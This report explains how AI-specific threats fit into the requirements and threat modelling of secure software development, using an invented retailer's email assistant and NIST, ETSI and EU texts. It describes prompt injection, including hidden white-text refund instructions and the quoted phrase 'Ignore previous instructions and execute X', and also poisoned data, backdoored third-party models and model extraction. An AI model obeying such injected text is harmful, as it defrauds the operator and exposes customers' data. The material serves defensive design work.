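# AI-specific threats in the requirements and risk assessment of secure software development

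## What a secure development lifecycle is, and what an AI component changes

A secure development lifecycle is a software process that assigns security tasks to every stage, from planning to maintenance. Before anyone writes code, a team decides what it has to protect, specifies what the system must do or prevent, works out how someone could attack the design, and judges which risks it can accept. These early tasks are long established and fairly well understood for ordinary programs. But a growing amount of software contains an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model together with its prompts, data and configuration. Examples include a hosted language model, an image classifier, and an agent, which is a model with tools that can take a series of actions. The early tasks still apply to such systems, but some of the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

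A development lifecycle is a formal or informal way of organising the work of building software, such as waterfall or agile. Few lifecycles treat security in any detail, according to Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They recommend adding security practices to whatever lifecycle a team already uses, so that fewer vulnerabilities reach the released software, those that do cause less damage, and the team removes root causes so that the same flaws don't recur. They also endorse what practitioners call shifting left, the principle that the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort and money it needs to reach a given level of it. Their broad view of vulnerabilities helps to explain why, since it covers not only coding bugs but also incorrect trust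 assumptions and outdated risk analysis, which a code scanner is unlikely to find.

Microsoft requires all its development teams to follow a well-documented version, the Security Development Lifecycle. It has five core phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification, release), with training before them and incident response after. The requirements are based on the kind of data the product will handle, known threats, regulations and lessons from past incidents. During design, the team diagrams the system, uses the diagram to look for threats, and adds the threats it must mitigate to the requirements, so the requirements keep changing after the requirements phase. Microsoft says the process leads to fewer and less severe vulnerabilities at lower cost. That may well be right, but a company's description of its own process is weak evidence.

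### The early outputs, and an invented example

An illustrative example is an imaginary retailer that receives 10,000 customer emails a month and builds an assistant to handle them. The assistant uses a third-party language model that runs on a supplier's computers and is accessed over the internet. For each email, it retrieves relevant company documents, such as the returns policy, from a document store and drafts a reply. It also has one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds of up to €200 each. This design is fairly ordinary. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a real business system in which language models process customers' emails and PDF attachments and help to produce market reports.

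Before building, the retailer's team would produce security objectives, security requirements, a threat model and a risk register. The objectives come first and are broad, for example that no customer should learn anything about another customer's orders. A security requirement turns an objective into a statement that someone can check, for example that the order-lookup tool returns only orders from the account whose owner sent the email. A threat model describes the system, what could go wrong with it and what the team will do about that. A risk register is a running list of risks, with a rating, a response and a responsible person for each.

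The team also uses the register to record residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen measures and that someone must accept. Booth and colleagues recommend this kind of record, in which a team notes its response to each risk and its reasons for any exception to the requirements, and periodically reviews the exceptions. They also recommend adding each mitigation to the requirements. If the retailer's team finds during threat modeling that a forged sender address could open someone else's order history, "verify the sender before any lookup" becomes a new requirement.

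### Threat modelling

Fifteen practitioners and academics wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which defines the activity as the analysis of representations of a system in order to bring out security and privacy concerns. They organise it around four questions:

- What are we working on? The team describes the system as it really is, including the parts that other companies run.
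- What can go wrong? The team looks for attacks and failures, usually with the help of a checklist.
- What will we do about it? Each threat gets a response, which may be a change to the design, a new requirement or a decision to accept the risk.
- Did we do well? The team checks both the analysis and the measures that came out of it.

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) words the last question as "Did we do a good job?", while the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which he co-wrote, uses "good enough". The Manifesto's looser wording is probably more realistic, since no team can show that it has thought of everything.

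To answer the question of what they are working on, many teams draw a data flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues list four kinds of element in a basic diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In the email assistant example, the customer and the model supplier are external entities. The program that assembles the text for the model is a process. The documents and order records are in data stores, and the emails, retrieved passages, draft replies and refund commands are data flows. Real diagrams get large quickly. The business system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

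Analysts then add trust boundaries, which are lines across which data or commands pass between parties that the designers trust to different degrees. An email from a stranger crosses one when it enters the retailer's system, and the customer's text crosses another on its way to the supplier. Designers put checks at these boundaries, so when the diagram omits one, the product tends to lack the check that belongs there.

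A team can look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types from Microsoft. STRIDE links kinds of element to kinds of threat (data stores to information disclosure, for example), and the analyst checks the diagram one element at a time. The right-hand column below is again an illustration.

| Threat type | Meaning | In the email assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster forges a customer's address and asks about her order |
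| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An outsider edits the returns policy in the document store |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the log does not link refunds to emails |
| Information disclosure | Data reaching someone with no right to it | A reply contains another customer's home address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A flood of messages blocks the queue |
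| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's own | A customer obtains a refund that only staff may approve |

A competent team would look for all six STRIDE threats in an ordinary web shop as well as in an AI system. An AI component changes how an attacker can bring them about, so several research groups have adapted STRIDE.

### Instructions and data in one channel

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is SP 800-218A, NIST's supplement for AI models to its Secure Software Development Framework. It describes "the blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data", together with the use of plain human language to operate the systems, as a unique challenge.

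When software queries a database, a careful programmer writes the query in advance and passes the customer's name as a separate value, so the database treats whatever the customer types as a name. A language model instead receives the retailer's instructions, the retrieved documents and the customer's email as one stretch of text, with no separate place for untrusted input. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that conversation and instruction share an input stream, so hostile text can work as a command. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part, which helps, but the model follows them only because of its training, and that is a weaker guarantee than the database gives.

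Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a visitor to a shop's chatbot enters "Ignore previous instructions and execute X" (Microsoft, 2026). In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside a document, email or web page that the model processes. The email assistant is exposed mainly to the indirect form. A customer's complaint could include an instruction to refund €200 to a new account, written in white on a white background so that staff glancing at the email would not notice it. The cap limits the loss on each refund, but fifty such emails would cost the retailer €10,000 if they all worked.

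Microsoft overstates the change when it concludes that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. Its own *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, which would be pointless if no boundaries remained. The boundary inside the prompt is gone, or nearly so, but the one between the model and the refund tool is intact, because ordinary code can refuse a payment of €201 whatever text led the model to request it.

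### Behaviour that comes from training

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so developers do not write its behaviour line by line. Booth and colleagues note in the AI supplement that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Version control works for the code that defines the model's structure but much less well for the collection and processing of the data, and they advise organisations to document whatever their secure practices do not cover. A reviewer at the retailer can read the code behind the refund cap and see that it holds, but she has to test the model to find out whether it resists a fraudulent email, because she cannot tell from the weights.

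Data poisoning, one of several attacks that follow from this, is tampering with data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its behaviour. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* applies the term to training data and distinguishes direct poisoning, which alters the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, which contaminates a source before the developers collect from it. In one of its examples, an insider labelling images for an abuse-detection model mislabels some of them so that the model misses certain kinds of abuse. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker trains an authentication model to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and the picture then gives access to every account.

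The retailer in the example does not train a model, but its assistant retrieves stored documents. Someone who changes "30 days" to "365 days" in the stored returns policy has poisoned the assistant's data, and the assistant will promise refunds that the company never offered. This differs from indirect prompt injection because the altered document contains a false statement and no command, so a filter for suspicious instructions would not catch it.

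Developers often train small models from scratch, but training a large one costs so much that they frequently adapt a pretrained model from elsewhere. This exposes them to tampered third-party models, which are files that someone has altered, before the developer obtains them, to misbehave or to attack the machine that runs them. Google gives the example of an attacker changing a layer in a model built with TensorFlow or Keras, two common toolkits, to make it perform malicious actions. If the model's normal work depends on that layer, removing the backdoor may mean training the whole model again. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to examine thoroughly, so developers cannot rely on inspection to find tampering. Customers of a hosted model never handle the file and have to rely on the supplier to guard against tampering.

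An evasion attack alters the input so that the model gets it wrong, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Chen and Babar (2023), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, describe an evasion attack that succeeded on all ten Android apps the attackers chose as representative. They connect this result to the similarity of such apps, as over 87% of those that used TensorFlow Lite, a toolkit for running models on phones, resembled one another in structure. Ten apps is a small sample, and the attackers had an advantage they would lack against a hosted model, because an app's model file sits on the phone, where anyone can study it.

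Other attacks aim at what the model contains:

- **Model extraction** is copying a model by querying it. Suppose a shop has trained its own model to score return requests for fraud. A gang submits thousands of requests, notes which ones pass, and trains an imitation on the answers. It can then rehearse evasion on the copy, out of the shop's sight.
- **Model inversion** is reconstructing information about the training data from a model's outputs. If a face-recognition service reports how confident it is that a picture shows a certain person, an attacker can adjust an image little by little to raise the score and may end up with a recognisable likeness of someone whose photograph he never had.
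- **Membership inference** is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often give more confident answers on examples from their training. If a clinic trained a model on its HIV patients, an attacker who already holds a man's medical details could use that confidence to learn that he was one of them.

In the email assistant example, inversion and membership inference are mostly the supplier's concern, because the model was not trained on data about the retailer's customers. They become the retailer's concern too if it fine-tunes a model on its archive of past emails.

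### Outputs that vary, and a model that someone else can change

Ordinary testing relies on a program repeating its correct answers. A generative model can produce different outputs from the same input, as Microsoft points out, so a team has to reason about a range of likely behaviour, including rare and severe failures. Many suppliers offer a setting that reduces the randomness. This narrows the variation for an identical email but does little when another customer makes the same request in other words. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. If it mishandled one email in a thousand, a test on twenty emails would very probably miss the fault, but at 10,000 emails a month the retailer would encounter it about ten times a month.

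The amount of work per request also varies, and so does the cost. Resource exhaustion is an attack that makes a system use up computing capacity or money. For example, an attacker could send the email assistant a few hundred messages with enormous attachments. The model would have to process each one in full, and the retailer pays the supplier for the volume of text. STRIDE classifies this as denial of service, but the assistant might keep working throughout, and the only damage might be a higher bill.

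The other disturbance comes from outside the team. Microsoft observes that model updates, new tools and changing agent behaviour outpace traditional review. If the model is hosted, the supplier can replace or retune it, so an assistant that passed its security tests in March may behave differently in May although nobody at the retailer has changed any code. The retailer's risk analysis can then become outdated without any decision on its part, and Booth and colleagues count outdated risk analysis among vulnerabilities.

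Their framework draft does contain a remedy for software updates in general: preferably the customer controls when an update takes effect, and it can roll back a bad one. A retailer that calls a hosted model has those options only if the supplier offers fixed versions and keeps the old ones running long enough for the retailer to test the new one. The time to settle this is before signing the contract, while the team is still writing requirements.

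## What standards and laws ask for at the start of an AI project

Most documents that call for security requirements and threat modeling for an AI component are voluntary. Two cover the early stages in some detail: NIST's SP 800-218A (July 2024) and the European standard EN 304 223 (December 2025). The main binding rules are in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. These apply only to certain systems and products. The retailer's email assistant would probably fall outside both, so the retailer would follow the standards by choice or because a contract required it.

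### Who has to do the work

SP 800-218A adds AI-specific advice to version 1.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), and a team must use the two together. Booth and colleagues wrote it for three audiences. AI model producers develop their own generative models or dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. AI system producers build software on such a model, and AI system acquirers buy products or services containing one. In the email assistant example, the supplier is a model producer and the retailer is a system producer.

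Booth and colleagues cover development, which includes collecting data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and integrating it into other software. They leave out deployment and operation, most data governance, and every kind of risk other than cybersecurity, so a team needs other guidance on privacy or intellectual property. They treat human-written and AI-generated code the same because they assume a team will check all of it before use.

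Each task has a code. PO.1.2, for example, is the second task of the first practice in the group "Prepare the Organization". The other groups are Protect the Software (PS), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV). Each task also has a priority:

- High means critically important to the security of AI model development, compared with other tasks.
- Medium means that the task directly supports that security.
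- Low means useful, but generally no more important than most other tasks.

Most tasks have AI-specific additions, labelled R for something the organisation should do, C for something it should consider doing, and N for further information. PO.1.2.R1, for example, is the first recommendation under PO.1.2. Booth and colleagues stress that this is a starting point and not a checklist, and they expect organisations to omit whatever does not fit. That is reasonable for a document with three audiences, but it makes a supplier's claim to follow SP 800-218A worth little until the customer knows which items the supplier left out.

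The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's (ETSI) *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is firmer. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for what it recommends. It contains 13 principles in five phases and names the groups primarily responsible for nearly all of them. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses.

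| Phase | Principles | Primarily responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers and system operators, with data custodians for 1 |
| Secure development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Developers and system operators, with data custodians for 5 and 7; developers alone for 8 |
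| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | No group named, but most duties fall on system operators |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers and system operators |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers and system operators |

One organisation can have several roles. The retailer would be the developer of its assistant, the system operator, and the data custodian for its order records and returns policy. ETSI uses "developer" both for a company that trains a model and for one that builds a system around another company's model. Taken literally, this would require the retailer as well as the supplier to document where public training data came from, although only the supplier can do that. NIST's terms are clearer because they separate model producers from system producers.

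The 13 principles came from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. ETSI issued them as a technical specification that April and as a full European standard in December. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published the earlier *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partner agencies in November 2023. The guidelines have four phases, and the later documents add a fifth for end of life. The guidelines also advise teams to model the threats to their system during design. ETSI lists them as a reference for seven of its principles, including the one on threats.

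National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard therefore has formal standing across Europe, but it isn't compulsory. ETSI mentions the AI Act only to explain which organisations may count as providers or deployers under the Act, so conforming to the standard doesn't necessarily satisfy the Act.

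### Requirements, including those for suppliers

ETSI's duties begin while an organisation is still deciding whether to create an AI system. Provision 5.1.2-1 requires it to document the business problem, the AI security risks and its strategies for mitigating them. The retailer would have to write down why a language model should be able to issue refunds when a web form might be enough. It might well conclude that the assistant should only draft replies.

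SP 800-218A assumes that the decision to build has been made and asks for three sets of requirements. PO.1.1 covers the organisation's own development infrastructure and processes, which have to include AI model development. It also recommends choosing model architectures and training techniques that follow good practice for security, privacy and reproducibility. PO.1.2 covers the software that the organisation builds. Its requirements should extend to model development, model operations and data science, and may come from laws, contracts or standards. SP 800-218A suggests reusing an existing data classification policy. If the retailer already classes customer correspondence as confidential, the same rule can apply to prompts and logs that contain it. Both tasks have high priority, but the additions describe what to do without explaining how and include no sample requirements for either task,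 so the team has to decide on the wording.

Under PO.1.3, the organisation should communicate its requirements to third parties that supply commercial components, including requirements for the security of AI model development. The task has only medium priority, which seems too low for a customer of a hosted model. The supplier controls the weights, the training data and the update schedule, and the contract may be the customer's only influence over them. Booth and colleagues recommend an agreement that specifies who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest that it has done its part. In the email assistant example, the retailer might ask for three months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model version, and for a promise not to train on customers' emails. A small retailer may not be able to negotiate either term, and would then have to choose between suppliers'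 standard terms.

ETSI goes further on external components, requiring the organisation to carry out due diligence and a risk assessment that covers AI-specific risks. A system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must have mitigating controls and give end-users access to a written justification, for instance that no other supplier existed. Developers and system operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, rather than rely only on the supplier's published results.

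A customer can also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a software package and how they relate to one another. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026), CISA and its partners revised the minimum contents of an SBOM in 2026 but added no fields specific to AI. An ordinary SBOM therefore omits model cards and data cards, which describe how a model was built and trained. CISA refers readers to the G7's May 2026 guidance for those documents. A retailer that asks only for "an SBOM" could receive an accurate list of software libraries but no information about the model, so it should ask for the cards by name.

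Under RV.2.2 of SP 800-218A, an organisation should set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. It should also consider being ready to stop at any time and continue by other means. This requirement is easy to miss because it comes at the end of the document, among the responses to vulnerabilities. But the other means have to exist beforehand, so they must be designed along with the rest of the system. For example, if the retailer wants to switch off its assistant on a busy Monday, it needs a queue in which staff can answer the emails.

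### Which threats the analysis should include

Task PW.1.1 asks for some form of risk modelling, such as threat modelling or mapping the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker could reach the system). It has high priority, and its one AI-specific recommendation is to include threats and vulnerabilities particular to AI models. Booth and colleagues give seven examples:

- poisoned training data
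- inputs or outputs that contain malicious code or other unwanted content
- hostile prompts that cause a denial of service
- attacks that come through suppliers
- leaks of information to people with no right to it
- stolen model weights
- data pipelines with the wrong settings

They add two considerations: updating the risk model periodically for later versions of the AI model and for models derived from it, and checking that the model cannot make significant security decisions without a human involved. The email assistant would fail this check if its language model decided whether an email came from the account's owner. The retailer could instead use ordinary code to compare the sender with the account record and refuse the lookup if they don't match.

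ETSI's main provision on threats, 5.1.3-1, requires developers and system operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems", but it says only that threat modelling "should" include regular reviews and address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A team could therefore meet this provision with a threat analysis that ignored all three attacks. Other provisions partly make up for this weakness by requiring the assessment before the decision to build and the assessment of external components to cover AI risks.

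Neither list names prompt injection, which is probably the most serious threat to the email assistant. Booth and colleagues mention "injection-style attacks" in their introduction, and the item on their list about unwanted content in inputs can be read to include prompt injection. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in the provision. Both documents also refer readers to lists from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and ETSI adds one from MITRE, a US research organisation. A team that follows up these references will find prompt injection, but it will miss the threat if it builds its checklist only from the printed examples.

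ETSI is better on the circumstances that create risk:

- **Permissions.** The AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs in order to function, and the organisation has to assess their risks. The assistant's refund tool would be an obvious case.
- **Changes of configuration.** The team has to address the risks of any new or changed setting, at any stage. If the retailer raised the refund cap from €200 to €500, it would have to look at the threats again.
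- **Surplus functions.** Developers have to manage the risk from abilities that the system does not use. If the model can read images but the assistant needs only text, the retailer could block images, and with them any instructions hidden in pictures.

When developers cannot resolve a threat, they have to tell system operators, who can then include it in their own threat models. A supplier that cannot fully prevent prompt injection would have to inform the retailer. System operators must in turn inform end-users, which is harder to do sensibly. If customers count as users of the assistant, a detailed notice about how an email can trigger a false refund would also reach fraudsters. ETSI recommends describing the risks, their potential impact and what to do about them, but gives no advice on how to do this without informing fraudsters.

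ETSI also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place. System operators choose controls based on their cost and the organisation's risk tolerance. ETSI provides no scale for rating the remaining risk and does not say who should accept it.

Design review follows the threat analysis. PW.2.1 asks for an automated check and a review by a qualified person who had no part in the design, to confirm that the design meets the requirements and addresses the identified risks. The task has high priority, but Booth and colleagues add nothing about AI to it. A reviewer who knows web applications well but has never assessed a language model gets no guidance here on what to look for.

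### Training data and model weights

SP 800-218A's largest change to SSDF 1.1 concerns things that ordinary software does not have. It adds six tasks to the framework.

| Task | What it asks for | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Monitor how software runs in development environments, to detect suspicious activity | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect the data used for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning from unauthorised access and changes | High |
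| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PW.3.1 | Before using data, check it for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track where the data came from, and record which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in the training and testing data | Medium |

Weights need protection because anyone who copies them has the model, and anyone who alters them can change its behaviour without touching the code. Under PS.1.3, an organisation should store weights apart from the training data, limit access to those who need it, and monitor the weights for changes. Depending on the risk, further measures include encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. A related task, PS.1.1, suggests considering a ban on all human access to weights.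 Microsoft similarly wants training data and weights to have the same level of protection as source code.

A project has to require logging before it collects training data, because the team can't reconstruct a missing log later. ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers later report that someone tampered with a website during a particular week, the developers can check whether they copied it that week.

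Most of these tasks belong to the retailer's supplier. PW.3 covers data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning, and ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, so neither covers the returns policy in the retailer's document store. Tampering with that policy would do immediate damage. More general provisions apply, such as ETSI's requirement for checks on data and inputs and NIST's recommendation to validate whatever enters the model, but the retailer would do better to write its own requirement about who may edit the document store and who approves the edits.

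If the retailer later fine-tuned a model on its archive of customer emails, it would become responsible for the data and weight tasks. It would also be responsible for following a recommendation under PS.3.2 to track models trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict their use to people who may already see that data. Without such a restriction, staff who are not allowed to read the archive might get parts of it out of the model.

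### Revisions, a repealed order and unfinished guidance

SP 800-218A builds on version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, which NIST is replacing. NIST published a public draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. According to its slides on the new version, NIST planned to have the final text by 31 March. However, the project's web page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed version 1.1 as final after it was updated on 13 April 2026.

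The draft adds two practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on robust and reliable updates, and new examples for several tasks, including PW.1.1 on risk modelling. SP 800-218A was written for version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific notes for either practice. This gap matters for PS.4, which is directly relevant to hosted models. In the meantime, a team can apply the draft's general advice on updates to its models.

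The order that led to SP 800-218A is also no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required NIST to produce a companion to the framework for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this had limited effect on the document. Booth and colleagues wrote it under NIST's continuing statutory duties on information security, NIST continued to list it as final, and NIST's newer AI work draws on it. It was voluntary for companies before the repeal and remains so. The main unresolved issue is that its definition of a dual-use foundation model comes from the revoked order.

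Microsoft's SDL for AI, announced in February 2026, extends the company's Security Development Lifecycle. It covers six topics:

- threat modelling for AI
- observability, which means being able to see what a system is doing
- protection of AI memory
- agent identity and access control
- publishing of models
- shutdown mechanisms

Microsoft promised practical guidance on each topic "in the coming months", but the announcement gives each only one line and contains no requirement that an outside team could adopt. Microsoft does have separate public advice on AI threat modelling. Microsoft defends the approach in the announcement by arguing that security policy fails when teams treat it as a checklist, and that AI requirements must allow for different uses while preserving the necessary security properties. It also says that good policy gives engineers examples of what "good" looks like and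 patterns to reuse. Both points are sensible, but the announcement supplies neither the examples nor the patterns. For now, the list is most useful as a reminder of topics to consider. For example, it might lead the retailer to decide what the assistant may remember from one customer's email when it answers the next.

Another NIST project, on control overlays for AI, could eventually give more precise instructions. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, the safeguards that US federal agencies choose from to protect their systems. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to a particular kind of system. A concept paper released on 14 August 2025 proposes overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline that covers only predictive AI.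 Its two examples are a system that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants.

The outline is written for organisations that already have the controls in NIST's moderate baseline, its standard set for systems of medium importance. It covers eleven sample controls, six of which are not in that baseline. One of the six is SA-11(02), which requires developers to carry out threat modelling and vulnerability analysis. An organisation can therefore meet the moderate baseline without asking its developers for a threat model, but the overlay would require one for predictive AI. The outline applies the same methods whether the organisation builds the system or buys it from a vendor. It also extends the analysis of proposed changes to cover model behaviour, since a minor configuration change can alter that behaviour considerably.

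NIST intended to publish the first two volumes as public drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (the quarter ended in June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists neither draft as of its 20 October 2026 update. The update announces that the project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), was renamed COSIS after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

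The overlay for AI developers would link the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A, which would help organisations that already use both. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes that mapping as "resources pending". The retailer's assistant would need the overlays for generative AI and single agents, but the project page has no outline of either.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article doesn't explicitly require a threat model, but a provider would probably need something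 very similar to decide which measures are appropriate or to defend that decision to a regulator.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it serves one of the listed purposes, which include recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. An applicant screening system like the one in NIST's outline would normally qualify. An assistant that answers emails about orders and pays small refunds probably would not, although the retailer should record its reasoning.

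These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed purposes and from August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even with the delay, a recruitment system whose design begins in late 2026 could easily reach the market after 2 December 2027, and it's much cheaper to design for Article 15 from the start than to make a finished system comply.

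The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires an early document more directly. Article 13 requires the manufacturer of a "product with digital elements", broadly any hardware or software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and document the assessment. The manufacturer must take the results into account from planning and design through to maintenance, and update the assessment as needed while it supports the product. It must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, which would include a model from another company. Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

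The retailer would also fall outside this duty, because it built the assistant for its own use and does not sell it. A software company that sold the same assistant for other shops to install would be a manufacturer and would need the assessment. The duty is general and prescribes no method for AI. For high-risk AI systems, however, the assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, according to a recital (part of the explanatory text before the articles). A product covered by both Acts can generally satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, so its manufacturer can plan one assessment for both.

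### Legal force and early outputs compared

| Document | Legal force | Early-stage output | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, SP 800-218A | Voluntary for companies | Requirements for processes, software and suppliers; a risk model that includes AI threats | How to word requirements; operation; retrieved documents |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Voluntary | A threat model made during design | Numbered provisions that an assessor could check |
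| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard | An assessment before the decision to build; a threat analysis; due diligence on suppliers | How to rate the remaining risk and who accepts it |
| Microsoft, SDL for AI | Company policy | Threat modelling, as one of six topics | The detailed requirements |
| NIST, overlays for SP 800-53 | None yet; discussion outline | Threat modelling by developers, for predictive AI | Generative AI and agents |
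| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Measures against listed AI attacks, designed in from the start | What level of security is "appropriate" |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Binding for products with digital elements, from 11 December 2027 | A documented cybersecurity risk assessment | A method for AI components |

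## Setting objectives: what the AI component may do and which risks are acceptable

When a team sets security objectives for an AI component, it must first decide whether to use AI at all. It then decides what the model may read and change, which outcomes are unacceptable, and who is responsible for each part. Although these decisions are easy to make on paper, they are hard to reverse once developers have built the rest of the system around the model's permissions.

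### Whether the task needs a model

Under NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a framework for managing AI risks, everyone involved shares responsibility for deciding whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose. The NCSC and CISA guidelines contain a similar check, according to ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security*. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries go further and suggest reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent.

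In the email assistant example, suppose customers ask where a parcel is in 4,000 of the 10,000 monthly emails. A tracking link in the dispatch notice would prevent many of these emails, and a web form that takes an order number could answer most of the rest. Neither the link nor the form could follow an instruction hidden in a message. Ordinary code should also calculate the size of refunds. A model is useful where customers describe a problem in their own words, because nobody can write rules for every possible wording.

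The team can also use a model for a narrower task. NIST's *Map*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, compares open-ended chatbots with a task-specific one that gives templated responses, and describes the risks of the second as easier to manage. The retailer's model could choose among forty approved replies instead of writing its own. A hostile email might make it choose the wrong reply, but could not make it invent a promise or copy out an address. Customers would get stiffer answers, which may be acceptable.

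Many projects start because someone wants to use AI, so there is often pressure to skip the decision about whether to go ahead. NIST says this decision should be independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests. At the retailer, a manager whose bonus depends on the launch should not make it alone.

### What the model may read and change

Read access is a risk because a model can reveal anything it reads to whoever receives its output. If the email assistant can search all orders, a fraudster can try to make it disclose someone else's address. If ordinary code checks the sender first and gives the model only that sender's orders, the model cannot disclose anyone else's. Permission to change things, which includes sending messages and editing documents as well as paying refunds, needs even more care.

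How strict the limits should be depends on whether the model can reliably ignore instructions hidden in what it reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, argues in the agency's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it may never be able to.

SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Passing the text as a separate value prevents this, because the database engine executes commands and stores data in different operations. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to prioritize their instructions, mark untrusted text or try to detect attacks. These measures can make an attack harder, but they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks. Blocking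 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, since an attacker can reword them endlessly.

David C therefore recommends treating the model as a confused deputy, a component that an attacker tricks into using privileges he lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". At worst, a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools, so ordinary code has to limit what those tools can do. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A model that reads strangers' emails would then have no privileged tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use for a language model.

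David C bases this argument on how the models work, not on experiments, and hedges it with phrases such as "very possible". The lack of a complete cure is also not enough to show that a team must limit the model's authority at the outset. No defence against fraud is complete, yet human staff are still allowed to pay refunds even though they sometimes fall for plausible stories.

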